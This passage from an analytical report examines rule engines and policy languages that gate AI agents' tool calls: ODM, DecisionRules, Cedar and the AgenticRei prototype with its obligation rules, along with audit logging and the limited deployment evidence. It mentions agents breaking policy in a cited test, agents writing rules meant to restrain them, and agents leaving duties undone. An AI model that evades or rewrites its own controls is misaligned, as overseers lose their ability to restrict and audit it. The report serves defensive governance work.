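IBM's Decision Assistant similarly turns a written policy into ODM rules, and Viaud says teams no longer need deep expertise to get started. The rules appear in ODM's usual editor, where business staff can review them as tables and sentences. DecisionRules, a smaller vendor, goes further by letting an AI model both create and run decision tables through MCP. A company should not let an agent create tables if the tables are supposed to restrain that agent.

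Microsoft's logs leave out prompts, tool arguments and model output by default, which protects customers' private data but prevents an auditor from replaying decisions. A company that wants both privacy and replay would have to store snapshots of this data separately and restrict who can read them.

### Duties that follow an allowed action

Many business rules attach a duty to an action they permit. For example, a rule might allow an agent to install software on a company's server but require it to notify the head of information security afterward. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that languages such as Rego and Cedar can't express this properly because they have no rule type for an obligation. A policy writer can add a separate rule that checks whether the agent sent the notification, but has to link it to the installation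 by hand.

Their alternative, AgenticRei, has four types of rule. Permissions and prohibitions work much as in Cedar. An obligation is a duty that arises because the system permits something, and a dispensation releases the agent from a duty. Rule writers can also state which of two particular rules takes priority, and can write one prohibition that covers a whole class of data, such as health records, and all its subclasses.

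In the banking example, an agent must present treasury approval to make a high-value payment. An approved payment then creates a duty to file a report within 15 days, and a dispensation removes that duty if the other party belongs to an exempt class. The accompanying text says that the duty applies above a reporting threshold, but the printed policy attaches it to every approved payment, so the new rule types evidently don't prevent errors in translating text into policy.

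When AgenticRei permits an action with a duty attached, it registers the duty and its deadline, lets the action run and adds a reminder to the result the agent receives. If the deadline passes, it alerts someone. The duty is always recorded, but as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the system can't make the agent carry it out. The enforceability theorem implies the same limit. Some duties don't need a new language. If a notification may be sent before the action, a gate can block the action until it has been sent. If the notification has to come afterwards, ordinary software can send it.

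The criticism is strongest for duties that take days and need evidence of completion, such as the bank's report. Joshi and colleagues propose that the recipient issue a signed receipt, which the system would store with the duty so that an auditor could list every unfulfilled duty. They overstate some of the other contrasts, because a Cedar author can write an exception into a prohibition with an "unless" clause, and Cedar's groups let one rule cover members added later. AgenticRei is still a prototype. It decides in under 10 milliseconds, but it simulates credential checks, and its developers have not yet connected it to a production agent platform.

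### Evidence from real deployments

Very little public evidence shows how these products perform for customers. The launch articles from AWS and Microsoft don't report how many calls a customer's gate has blocked, how many of those blocks were right, or what happened when a rule was missing. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests and says that 99% of policy decisions take less than a tenth of a millisecond. These figures relate to the software's quality and speed, but don't show whether customers' rules match their policies.

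Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, since the product launched in May. Registered agents are listed in an inventory, but their tool calls may or may not be checked, so the figure does not measure how many agents have a rule layer.

QCon AI Boston's *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, the announcement of a talk by a longtime developer of the Drools rule engine, mentions a deployment at a large, unnamed financial company. The company's decision models process millions of evaluations a day from a data pipeline. Agents can also call the same models as a skill, but the announcement includes no figures for that use.

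The only reported comparison of violation rates is second-hand. *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a post by PolicyLayer, a company in the same business, cites an internal Microsoft test in which 26.67% of results broke the policy with instructions in the prompt alone and none did with the toolkit. The test may have been small, since 4 violations in 15 scenarios would give that percentage. Zero violations would also be expected if the testers wrote the rules for the scenarios they ran. The post doesn't report how much legitimate work the toolkit blocked.

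Microsoft's documentation for the specification, which was still in public preview, also quotes companies that support it. IBM says it has used the specification to build secure and governed agents for clients, and KPMG says the private preview helped it move agents into a governed setting. Neither company gives figures or describes a case in which a rule stopped an action.
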